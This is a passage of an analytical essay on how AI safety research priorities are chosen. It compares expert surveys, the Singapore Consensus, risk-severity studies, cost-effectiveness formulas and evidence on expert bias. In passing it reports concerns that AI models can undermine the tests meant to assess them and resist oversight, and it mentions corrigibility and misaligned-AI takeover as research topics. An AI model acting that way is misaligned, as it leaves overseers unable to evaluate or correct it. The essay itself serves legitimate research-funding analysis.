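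O'Brien and colleagues looked for "important and distinct approaches" when they drew up the list, but they did not test whether a different list would have changed the result. A future survey could test this with little extra effort by giving half the panel a list of broad areas and the other half a list of narrower ones, then reporting which areas kept their position in both.

### The Singapore Consensus

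The main alternative to a ranked list is a consensus document, and the two editions of the Singapore Consensus are the leading examples in AI safety.

For the 2025 edition, the eight members of the planning committee wrote a consultation draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on 13 other sources, including research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the 13 was the review by Usman Anwar and colleagues that O'Brien and colleagues had used as the starting point for their own list. Agreement between the Consensus and the survey on a topic is therefore not independent confirmation.

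The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on April 26, 2025, and the organizers revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. They came from the large American AI companies, universities such as Tsinghua and Stanford, and government institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The three parts of the 2025 text roughly follow the life of an AI system:

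- *Risk assessment* is the study of how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes audits, benchmarks, forecasts, and "metrology", which is work on making measurements precise and repeatable.
- *Development* covers specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly, and verifying that it does it.
- *Control* means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when something goes wrong.

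The drafters faced the boundary problem too. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons counts as control if "the system" means the language model, and as development if it means the model plus its filter. (Their caption mixes up the area numbers, but the explanation just before it is clear.) They said they did not consider their definitions better than anyone else's. The choice mattered little because their agenda was unranked, so an item gained nothing from being in one part instead of another.

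The meeting for the second edition, in May 2026, was about as large, with participants from 13 countries. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* (2026), a background page from Singapore's government agency for media and communications, attributes the revision to a year of progress in AI, including improvements from new training methods. The steering committee had grown to 14 members, and contributors included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

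When the drafters made societal resilience a fourth part, they also moved older material into it. Tracing the origin of AI-generated images and text counted as control research in 2025 and as resilience research in 2026, although the work is the same. In a survey like the one by O'Brien and colleagues, such a move could have changed who rated the topic, or whether anyone did. Most of the new part has no counterpart among the survey's 105 sub-areas.

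The 2026 edition names three priorities as critical in light of the past year:

- *Preventing misuse and withstanding it.* Incidents have multiplied, above all cyberattacks and AI-made sexual abuse images. Models with new cyber capabilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.
- *Safety of open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Common benchmarks put them only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.
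- *Evaluations, alignment and control for AI that resists oversight.* Models can undermine the tests meant to assess them, and developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so that the people in charge may struggle to understand their own safeguards.

None of the survey's sub-areas is specifically about open-weight models. The nearest one, which includes unlearning, ranked 67th.

### Areas of mutual interest

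Both editions single out *areas of mutual interest*, meaning research that rivals can share with little harm to their own interests. The usual comparison is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. In AI, candidates include risk thresholds, incident reporting, and mechanisms built into chips that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets.

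This idea comes partly from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which compares the risks of cooperation in four areas of technical safety research. The paper warns that CBRN evaluations can involve national security information that might leak to the other side. Singapore AISI, by contrast, describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities in general as a shared global interest. Whether rivals can safely cooperate therefore depends on the kind of evaluation, so "evaluation" is too broad a domain for making that decision.

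A government that wants to work with a rival will therefore rank domains differently from a private foundation. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about sharing, and a single score could hardly have reflected the answer.

### What an agenda adds and what it leaves out

The Consensus contains information that no score would convey. On child safety and sexual imagery, Singapore AISI judges the science comparatively mature and sees the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. A funder who read only that the topic was "important" might pay for more research when the need is for adoption. The same text recommends filtering training data under three separate headings: biological and chemical weapons, child safety, and open-weight models. Scoring each item separately would hide the fact that one method serves all three. It is also informative that Chinese and American researchers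 put their names to a common list, whatever the order of the items.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, says that a key goal of the 2025 meeting was "identifying and prioritising" research areas. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, calls the result a roadmap. But the closest either edition comes to a ranking is the 2026 list of three critical priorities, which are at most an upper tier. Each of the three is also far broader than anything in the survey, which makes it easier to agree on.

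Readers also can't see who disagreed. The conclusion of the 2026 edition acknowledges that the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritize its research objectives, but it does not give the competing rankings. The accounts of the drafting do not explain how many objections would have kept a topic out. The 2025 chapter on control has a paragraph on agent foundations and on "corrigibility", the property of letting people correct or shut down a system. These topics are close to alignment theory. The 2026 chapter on control has no such paragraph, and its readers cannot tell whether the contributors had lost confidence in the subject or the drafters were just tidying the text. A survey would at least have given readers two averages to compare.

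The most serious gap for a funder is the lack of a budget. IMDA argues that countries need to cooperate to "optimise limited resources", but drafters can add a priority to an agenda without giving up another, which a foundation with $10 million cannot do. The 2026 text gives well-argued support for uplift studies, agent monitoring, tamper-resistant unlearning and DNA screening, but doesn't indicate which to drop if the foundation can't fund them all.

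## Importance and usefulness: what the raters are asked to judge

Premise 2 is that a domain's score tracks how much good the next grant would do there. O'Brien and colleagues asked their specialists to rate importance and tractability, rather than asking this directly, and multiplied the two average ratings. So the premise holds only if both ratings measure something a funder needs and multiplying them preserves that information.

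### Grave risks and useful research

The worst danger is not necessarily where research money should go. The Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 is the best evidence on which dangers experts think are worst, but it provides little guidance on which research to fund.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

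They did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are. In "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
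| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These are the five most severe risks of the 24. Their average severities differ by only 0.05 points, so the order within the five means very little. The chances of catastrophe separate them better, although the uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval for power centralization runs from 12% to 25%). The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts could name the three risks that worried them most.

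Funders should care most about the difference between the two scenarios. Under pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by 9 for cyberattacks and weapons, and by 8 for AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Environmental harm and dangerous capabilities each still had a 12% chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

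These drops may not show a funder how far each risk could be reduced. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the ratings of the gravest risks fell furthest. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may believe that work on them is already under way, or the ratings may have had further to fall because they started higher. The study does not show which of these explains the drops. The description of the second scenario was also deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined a new law and another a better filter, neither of which is the same as a research grant.

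Saeri and colleagues say they never asked how tractable any risk was, but their public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents several of the experts' comments as views on the "tractability" of the most severe harms.

A serious risk may have no useful research to fund. Saeri and colleagues attribute power centralization largely to market structure and the existing advantages of powerful firms, and they suggest competition policy and labor protections as remedies. A technical safety grant would probably do little to reduce it. Research on a smaller risk can also avert more harm than research on a larger one. Suppose one risk threatens 1,000 units of harm and another threatens 100. If the best research that $10 million can buy would cut the larger risk by 0.1% and the smaller one by 5%, the money would avert 1 unit of harm in the first case and 5 in the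 second.

Risks and research domains don't match one to one. The same model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several risks at once. A domain may therefore be worth more than its contribution to any single risk suggests.

### How much harm a solution would avert

The importance statement in the 2025 survey is closer to what a funder needs because it covers solutions as well as dangers. Raters judged whether a solution would "significantly" reduce the risk of severe harm.

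How strongly raters agree with a statement like this doesn't necessarily show how much harm they expect a solution to avert. Suppose a rater is certain that solving one problem would prevent 1,000 deaths, and thinks that solving another has a 10% chance of preventing human extinction and would otherwise do nothing. The rater would naturally answer "strongly agree" for the first problem. For the second, "disagree" is a reasonable answer because the solution would probably not reduce the risk, yet the expected number of lives saved is about 800 million. Many raters may well have read "strongly agree" as "by a lot", which would help, but we can't tell from the answers which raters did.

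The scale also leaves little room to distinguish between the sub-areas rated most important. Of the 76 ranked sub-areas, 40 averaged at least 4 out of 5 on importance, compared with 17 on tractability. Two averaged 5.00, and a rater who thought one of them was a thousand times more valuable than the other could not have expressed that on the scale.

The survey defined severe harm as at least 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, with no upper limit. Preventing an accident that would kill 101 people and preventing extinction could therefore both earn full marks, although extinction would kill about 80 million times as many people. Many AI safety funders are in the field mainly because of that difference. The financial threshold is also fairly low. Saeri and colleagues first set the lower bound for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because existing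 estimates put some current damage above $10 billion.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted concrete thresholds that experts from different backgrounds could understand, and they point out that nuclear regulators also use numerical goals for the risk of death. That is a fair defense of having a threshold, but a regulator only has to decide whether a reactor is safe enough, while a funder choosing between two domains needs to know how far each one exceeds the threshold.

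More levels help only up to a point. The Delphi scale has separate levels for 1 to 99 deaths, up to a million, and more than a million, but its top level still includes both 1.1 million deaths and extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its examples may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Averaging the levels can also hide large differences in expected deaths. A risk certain to kill 1,000 people is at level 4. A risk with an equal chance of killing 50 people (level 3) or two million (level 5) also averages level 4, but its expected death toll is about a million.

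Harm is also difficult to judge because it depends on the alternative, as one of the Delphi panelists pointed out. The panelist gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. Whether the formula "causes" those deaths depends on what would replace it, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. The value of a research solution also depends on what would happen without it. If companies would solve the problem a year later anyway, a grant provides only one extra year of the benefit.

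The importance statement also assumes that people will use the solutions. Gekker and colleagues note that cost, poor integration and weak organizations can delay or prevent the adoption of existing security fixes. Two domains can deserve the same importance rating even if companies would adopt the results of one within weeks and ignore those of the other.

### Good done per extra dollar

People who compare charitable causes have a standard way to get from the size of a problem to the value of a donation. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the factors mathematically in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, presented that version to a wider public. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* restates the three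 definitions:

| Factor | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ share of the problem solved | 10 units of harm averted per 1% solved |
| Tractability | Share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources | 0.1% solved per 1% rise |
| Neglectedness | Proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollars | 2% rise per extra $1 million |

Multiplying the factors gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other units cancel. The share of the problem solved is the denominator in importance and the numerator in tractability, so it cancels. The rise in resources cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. In the example, 10 × 0.1 × 2 gives 2 units of harm averted per extra $1 million.

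The invented domain already receives $50 million, so another $1 million is a 2% rise. If it received $500 million, the same $1 million would be a 0.2% rise and would avert only 0.2 units. The next dollar would do a tenth as much good, even though the problem would be just as large and just as hard to solve.

O'Brien and colleagues use "tractability" in another sense. Their raters judged what an *additional* $10 million over two years would achieve, which corresponds to the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. In the standard scheme, that is tractability times neglectedness. The promise score therefore already accounts for neglectedness, and a funder who multiplied it by a separate neglectedness score would count neglectedness twice.

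Raters may not have followed the logic of this wording. To answer properly, they had to know roughly how much money a sub-area already received, and the survey didn't tell them. For example, a specialist might "strongly agree" because $10 million would pay for excellent tests of biological risks, without considering that AI companies and government institutes are already building such tests. If those organizations would have paid for the same tests anyway, the extra money would achieve much less than the specialist expected.

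The promise score also multiplies the value of solving a whole problem by the likelihood of making some progress on it. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on rough estimates of this kind, describes a related error. Someone sees that almost nobody works on an enormous problem, such as how to allocate the resources of space, and concludes that it deserves a lot of money. But people may be able to make progress on only a small part of it today. The essay suggests judging only that part and reducing the importance score to match.

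Alignment theory may be an example. A complete theory of safe machine behavior could be very valuable, but a two-year grant pays for at most part of one, and the value of that part depends on whether partial solutions are useful. The standard formula is simplest if each percent of a problem solved does equal good. In security this is often false, because an attacker can use any weakness that remains.

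The standard factors have an advantage over the survey's ratings because their product is in real units and so does not depend on how a problem is divided. Suppose a problem will take 20 years to solve. We can describe tomorrow's research on it as solving one seven-thousandth of a big problem or the whole of a tiny one. Importance and tractability differ greatly between the two descriptions, but the differences cancel when the factors are multiplied. The survey's five-point answers have no units, so their product may change if the problem is divided differently.

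The 100x essay bears more directly on the scores. It argues that if each doubling of resources produces the same progress, the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range, while one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another. The assumption is debatable, particularly for research that needs one rare insight. But the survey's scale is too narrow to show even much smaller differences. The top-ranked sub-area's promise score is only 4.6 times the bottom one's, and no two sets of answers could produce scores that differ by more than a factor of 25.

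### Multiplying agreement by agreement

O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two scores because, in their view, areas "must excel in both dimensions to warrant prioritization". This is sensible as a policy, since money is poorly spent on a vital problem where nobody can make progress or on an easy problem that hardly matters.

Multiplying the ratings works less well as arithmetic, because multiplication makes sense for quantities with a real zero, such as dollars or deaths, and agreement ratings don't have one. "Strongly disagree" was coded as 1, but it could just as reasonably have been coded as 0, with "strongly agree" as 4.

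The survey codes answers from 1 to 5, and a topic's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. Supply-chain integrity scores 13.71 (4.57 × 3.00) and ranks 41st. Adversarial training for alignment, which trains models on inputs designed to make them misbehave, scores 13.68 (3.80 × 3.60) and ranks 42nd. Coding the same answers from 0 to 4 reverses their order, because supply-chain integrity then scores 7.14 (3.57 × 2.00) and adversarial training scores 7.28 (2.80 × 2.60).

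The 2023 governance survey coded the same five answers from −2 to 2. That coding would badly distort the scores here, because two negative ratings multiply to a positive score. The lowest-ranked sub-area in the 2025 survey, which averaged below "neutral" on both statements, would score 0.67. Supply-chain integrity would score zero because its tractability was rated neutral.

There are other ways to combine the answers. A funder could add the averages, which is less strange than it sounds. If each step on the scale stood for, say, a tenfold difference, adding the answers would amount to multiplying the quantities behind them. Or a funder who really wants excellence on both counts could rank each sub-area by the lower of its two averages. Applied to all 76 sub-areas, these rules give the following ranks:

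| Sub-area | Multiply, coded 1–5 | Multiply, coded 0–4 | Add | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of LLM agents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 41 | 42 | joint 33 | joint 57 |
| Adversarial training for alignment | 42 | 41 | 43 | joint 31 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 48 | joint 36 | joint 67 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

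The choice of rule hardly affects the ranking of sub-areas whose average ratings for importance and tractability are similar. The top ten are the same, in the same order, whether the scale starts at 1 or at 0. The effect is large for important but hard topics such as access control, which had one of the highest importance ratings in the survey but can rank 36th or 67th depending on how heavily a funder penalizes low tractability.

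Multiplying the two scores doesn't enforce the policy O'Brien and colleagues intended, which was to favor research that excels in both dimensions. Research on the limits of LLM reasoning scored 5.00 and 3.50, so it did not excel in both, but it still tied with work on validating interpretability methods, which did. Their intended filter, a minimum of 4 on both scales, would enforce the policy better.

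The result is fairly reassuring for the foundation with $10 million. Agent oversight is in the top ten under all four rules, while the highest-ranked alignment theory topic, verifiable architectures, stays in 45th place. A funder interested in hardware security has to choose a rule first, and the survey provides no basis for that choice.

### An agenda that counts effort and existing work

Gekker and colleagues, from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organizations, tried to account for effort and neglectedness as well as importance. Their workshop participants added ideas to a list of 60 possible projects and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. A second group of experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched publications, company blogs and code repositories for serious existing work on it.

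They combined the results in a single formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If four others already exist, the new one gets credit for a fifth of the value. This is a crude measure of neglectedness, since a team of three can count as much as a large government program, and secret work in companies doesn't count at all. When companies share reports of security incidents, each new participant makes the system more useful to the others, but the formula gives each one less credit. Still, raters didn't have to guess how crowded a field was while also rating its importance.

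They also scored importance differently, converting the five answers to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions that participants had seen. Unlike the 2025 survey's scale, this one makes the top answer worth ten times the next and allows the bottom answer to count a project as harmful.

The conversion greatly changes the scores. The published averages and variances of the 2025 survey show that seven of the nine raters of agent oversight strongly agreed that it was important, one agreed and one was neutral. Of the 16 raters of latent capabilities, seven strongly agreed, eight agreed and one was neutral. The averages are 4.67 and 4.38 on the survey's scale, but would be 79 and 49 on the converted scale. The gap widens because the converted average depends almost entirely on how many people gave the top answer. This is a weakness with a small panel, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge.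 If ten people all answer 4, the converted average is 10, and if three of them move up to 5, it is 37.

These are some of the resulting scores:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
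| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-level red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

A public hub is about a fifth as important as confidential computing, but roughly a hundred times as cost-effective. Funders who ranked projects by importance alone would miss this cheap fix for a lesser problem. Across the 20 projects with published figures, importance varies about fivefold and cost-effectiveness about a hundredfold, so the cost-effectiveness list mostly ranks projects by how easy and how neglected they are.

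Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest, and that no single organization can take on all of them. A deterrence strategy, for instance, might cost little to write, but it needs the agreement of half a dozen parts of the US government, which a foundation can't buy.

The published list of cost-effective priorities leaves out one of the best. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but they appear only on the importance list, where they are seventh. Background checks for staff, which came 11th on cost-effectiveness, appear in the list of ten instead. A funder looking for projects that do well on both counts should start with the appendix. (Irregular sells audits and red-teaming, as the paper discloses. RAND asked independent reviewers to check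 whether the method favored the authors' interests.)

The foundation's favorite topic, "agent oversight", could cover both agent permissions and a risk framework for agents. By these figures, the permissions project is more important, but the framework is nearly 30 times as cost-effective. Even a good score for agent oversight as a whole would not show which of the two to fund.

### Critch's separate scores

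An older exercise gave each research area three separate scores instead of a combined one. In his 2020 post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored each area out of ten for how much it would help prevent human extinction, how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from it, and how neglected it was. The scores are Critch's own, and he calls them entirely subjective. Earlier that year, he and David Krueger had described many research directions in *AI research considerations for human existential safety* without arguing for any order among them.

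Two of the areas show what the separate columns add:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Out-of-distribution robustness means that a system keeps working in situations unlike those it was trained on. Critch gave it 1 out of 10 for helpfulness because he predicted that companies would mostly use the progress to release their products sooner, with systems no more reliable at release than before. The prediction is disputable, but it is the right kind of thing to consider. A rater in the 2025 survey could accept it and still agree that solving the problem would make AI safer, because the survey statement didn't mention how companies would respond.

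Agent foundations is mathematical work on what an agent is and how it should reason. It includes embedded agency, which ranked 59th in the survey. Critch was not very enthusiastic about the direct benefits of agent foundations either, but thought that people would learn a lot from it. A funder might reasonably support it as training for researchers who will later work on something else. The survey's score left out this benefit because the tractability statement covered only progress on a sub-area's own problems.

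Critch used "neglect" to mean a lack of technical progress, however much attention the area was getting, whereas neglectedness in the standard factorisation means a lack of resources. A field that has received plenty of money and achieved little is therefore neglected by Critch's definition, which sounds like a reason to fund it further. Under the standard definition, its funding means it is not neglected, and its poor record suggests low tractability. Funders who put "neglect" scores from different sources into one formula could easily mistake a sign of low tractability for a reason to give more money.

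### Asking for the quantity itself

The most direct remedy would be to ask experts how much harm an extra $10 million would avert in each domain. Few could answer with any confidence, but a survey could calculate the answer from quantities they know better, using the method of the Dutch chicken-carcass study. Raters could estimate how many people a failure might harm, what share of the problem a team of ten could solve in two years, and how likely companies would be to use the result. The organizers could look up present spending, much as Gekker and colleagues counted existing projects.

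The final figures would be very uncertain, since errors in each estimate multiply. But readers could see which estimate made one domain look better than another and replace it. They can't correct a promise score this way, even if they know exactly how much funding a field already receives.

Premise 2 is true only in a loose sense. The raters did consider extra money, and their judgment that agent oversight is both more important and more tractable than verifiable architectures doesn't depend on the arithmetic. But the promise scores, 19.70 and 13.06, are no evidence that a dollar spent on agent oversight does one and a half times as much good as a dollar spent on verifiable architectures, and the true ratio might be 1.1 or 100.

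## Who counts as an expert, and whether experts favour their own field

Premise 3 holds only if the raters know enough to score a domain and also score it fairly. Scoring a domain well takes at least three kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them.

A specialist in interpretability knows which methods work and which celebrated results failed to replicate. A generalist, such as someone who has directed research in several areas, knows less about each one but can compare them. A grant-maker knows what money can achieve, such as whether any good people are left to hire, how long a new team takes to produce something useful, and whether an AI company would have paid for the work anyway.

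O'Brien and colleagues' two statements called for different kinds of expertise. To judge whether solving a problem would "significantly" reduce the risk from AI, a rater has to compare it with everything else that could go wrong, which requires a generalist's knowledge. Experience of spending similar sums helps in judging what $10 million would do in two years. But the raters were mostly specialists, since O'Brien and colleagues had looked for people who had published in each sub-area and let them choose which categories to rate. Most scores therefore probably come from people who work in the area they scored or a closely related one.

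Experts who rate their own field have a stake in the result, since a high rank could bring them grants, students and prestige. People also tend to enter a field because they already think it matters, so an interpretability researcher who gives interpretability a 5 may be sincere. The effect for a funder is much the same either way, because a panel made up of each field's own enthusiasts will tend to score every field highly.

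Asking outsiders can counter any tendency of experts to favour their own field, but outsiders know less and may rate a domain by its reputation or by the last paper that made the news.

### Evidence from grant review

Medical research funders have faced this dilemma for decades, and economists have measured both sides of it. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Good scientists get cited more, so close applicants might score better on merit alone. Li therefore compared applicants who were close to the same number of committee members but to different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence over a committee than temporary ones and are otherwise similar, so any advantage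 from being close to more permanent members is probably not due to the quality of the application.

Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant biased the committee in the applicant's favor, raising the chance of funding by about 2%. But committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when the work was close to a permanent member's own, judging by the publications and citations that followed. Li estimated that the benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. If committees had treated these applicants like strangers, losing both the bias and the knowledge, the research they funded would have been 2 to 3% worse.

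Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite bias, with reviewers giving lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. They ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 reviewers, who each scored 15, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the lower scores to experts seeing more of the flaws in work they know well. Reviewers also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

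Li's reviewers knew whose application they were reading and argued about it in a committee, while Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers scored alone, without seeing applicants' names. Both results could therefore be real, with reviewers favoring people in their own field but judging its ideas severely.

It is less clear which study applies to a survey of AI safety research. The 53 specialists scored alone, and they scored topics rather than colleagues, which resembles the Boudreau experiment. But they read only a short description of each sub-area, with no methods section to criticise. Grant reviewers also mostly compare projects within a field, so neither study directly tests whether people overrate their whole field relative to others. I wouldn't be very confident about the direction of the bias from these two studies alone.

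### How much bias it would take

Favoritism distorts a ranking only when some groups of specialists favor their own field more than others do. If every group inflated its own field's scores by half a point, the order of the list would barely change.

Based on the published averages, agent oversight would tie with verifiable architectures, the highest-ranked alignment theory topic, only if its raters had inflated both of their averages by about 0.8 points and the other group had inflated nothing. That is a lot on a scale four points wide. In the 2023 governance survey, whose scale was equally wide, company employees and academics differed by 0.38 points on average. A bias of that size would not overturn the foundation's preference for agent oversight.

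Even a small bias towards experts' own fields would make the order of adjacent ranks unreliable. If both of agent oversight's averages were 0.07 points too high, correcting them would bring it level with cyber evaluations, which ranks one place lower.

The bottom of the list also suggests that specialists don't always favour their own field. The three people who gave the mathematics of training errors an average of 2.00 for importance had all chosen deep learning theory as a category that matched their expertise. But they may have been thinking of work in a neighbouring area rather than their own.

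The 2025 survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own fields. A University of Queensland news release (2026) about the Delphi study of 24 risks describes anonymity as a way to limit the influence of individual interests. But anonymity doesn't remove a panelist's wish to see a field well funded, and it can hide that wish from readers.

A future survey could stay anonymous and still include the question "Do you work on this?" for each item. It could also have each specialist score two or three sub-areas outside their own category. Suppose insiders rate domain A at 4.5 and domain B at 4.3, while outsiders rate them at 4.0 and 4.2. The funder would then know that the order depends on which group they believe. Li's results are a reason to publish both sets of scores instead of discarding the insiders' scores.

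### Different panels, different answers

Estimates of the danger from AI vary with the kind of expert. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) summarizes a 2022 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. One group was "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

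| Group | Median estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The intervals for the three groups of subject experts overlap, so their order may be due to chance. The superforecasters and the general existential risk experts differ by more than a factor of twelve, which is harder to attribute to chance. Either group could be right. People who study extinction may know more about it, or may have chosen the work because they were unusually worried.

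The concerns also differ between surveys. The top concerns among 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, included labor market disruption, democratic backsliding, and "regulatory capture", in which AI companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them. None of these was on the 2025 survey's list, so its specialists could not have ranked research on them.

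### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The sharpest contrast with the 2025 survey comes from people who lead organizations or shape opinion in the field. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the people who were due to attend. The summit is a small meeting, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, about risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organizers publish their answers.

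The respondents' median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power over its future before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would arrive by 2033.

In one question on resources, respondents rated whether the community working on existential risk should put more or less effort, "on the current margin", into each of several problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by making an authoritarian state permanent, had the strongest support. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future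 good and not just survivable, averaged +0.51.

Takeover by a misaligned AI, the danger most people associate with this community, received an average score of −0.14. The negative figure came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned toward more resources. Part of the disagreement over funding therefore came from different expectations about when AGI will arrive. The average would also have been about zero if just eight people had answered one step higher.

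In the other question, respondents picked up to three fields of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States received the most votes. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, with votes from 15% of the 58 who answered. If everyone had used all three votes, the average field would have received votes from 21%.

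This result doesn't contradict the finding that 52 of 53 specialists saw a highly promising technical direction. The specialists judged technical topics one at a time, while the leaders had to choose between technical research and everything else. A leader can think interpretability is valuable and still believe it has enough money compared with diplomacy.

Some of the comments drew on the kind of knowledge grant-makers have. One respondent thought all the problems were extremely important and had answered mainly by how neglected each seemed. Another wanted less attention to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. A third objected that the answer to the question about fields depended heavily on who was giving the money and how. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talent than of funding. If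 they are right, the next $10 million for agent oversight may do less than the specialists supposed, unless some of it goes to training people.

### Who chose the leaders?

A critic soon objected to the published results, arguing that the organizers had selected attendees partly for agreement with one cluster of ideas and had given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas. Several widely read memos urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organizers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety. The critic guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, so the poll mostly drew more attention to views that were already prominent.

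The organizer who replied agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, that the program featured talks on AI-enabled takeover, and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organizers had highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon ordered them by attendees' votes, and memos on the dangers of aligned AI did well in the voting. Many attendees would have thought about these questions long before. The organizer also thought it likely that many had answered before opening the memos or seeing the full program, but acknowledged not having full data on this.

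The reply is reasonable about the reading list, and the organizers could test it by comparing early answers with late ones. It is a much weaker answer to the concern about who was invited, because the survey would still describe the opinions of the people the organizers chose even if nobody had read the memos.

Another commenter named five schools of thought that the summit's central cluster doesn't cover well, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter cared less about how many seats each school had than about whether the organizers had invited the strongest critics of the prevailing view. That is a good test for any panel, and it is easy to apply because an organizer can usually name those critics quickly.

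The critic's complaint about the wording may matter more for funding. Some respondents probably marked "more" for everything, as though the budget could grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where every "more" required a "less" elsewhere. An average of −0.14 means something quite different under each assumption.

### What AI researchers in general want

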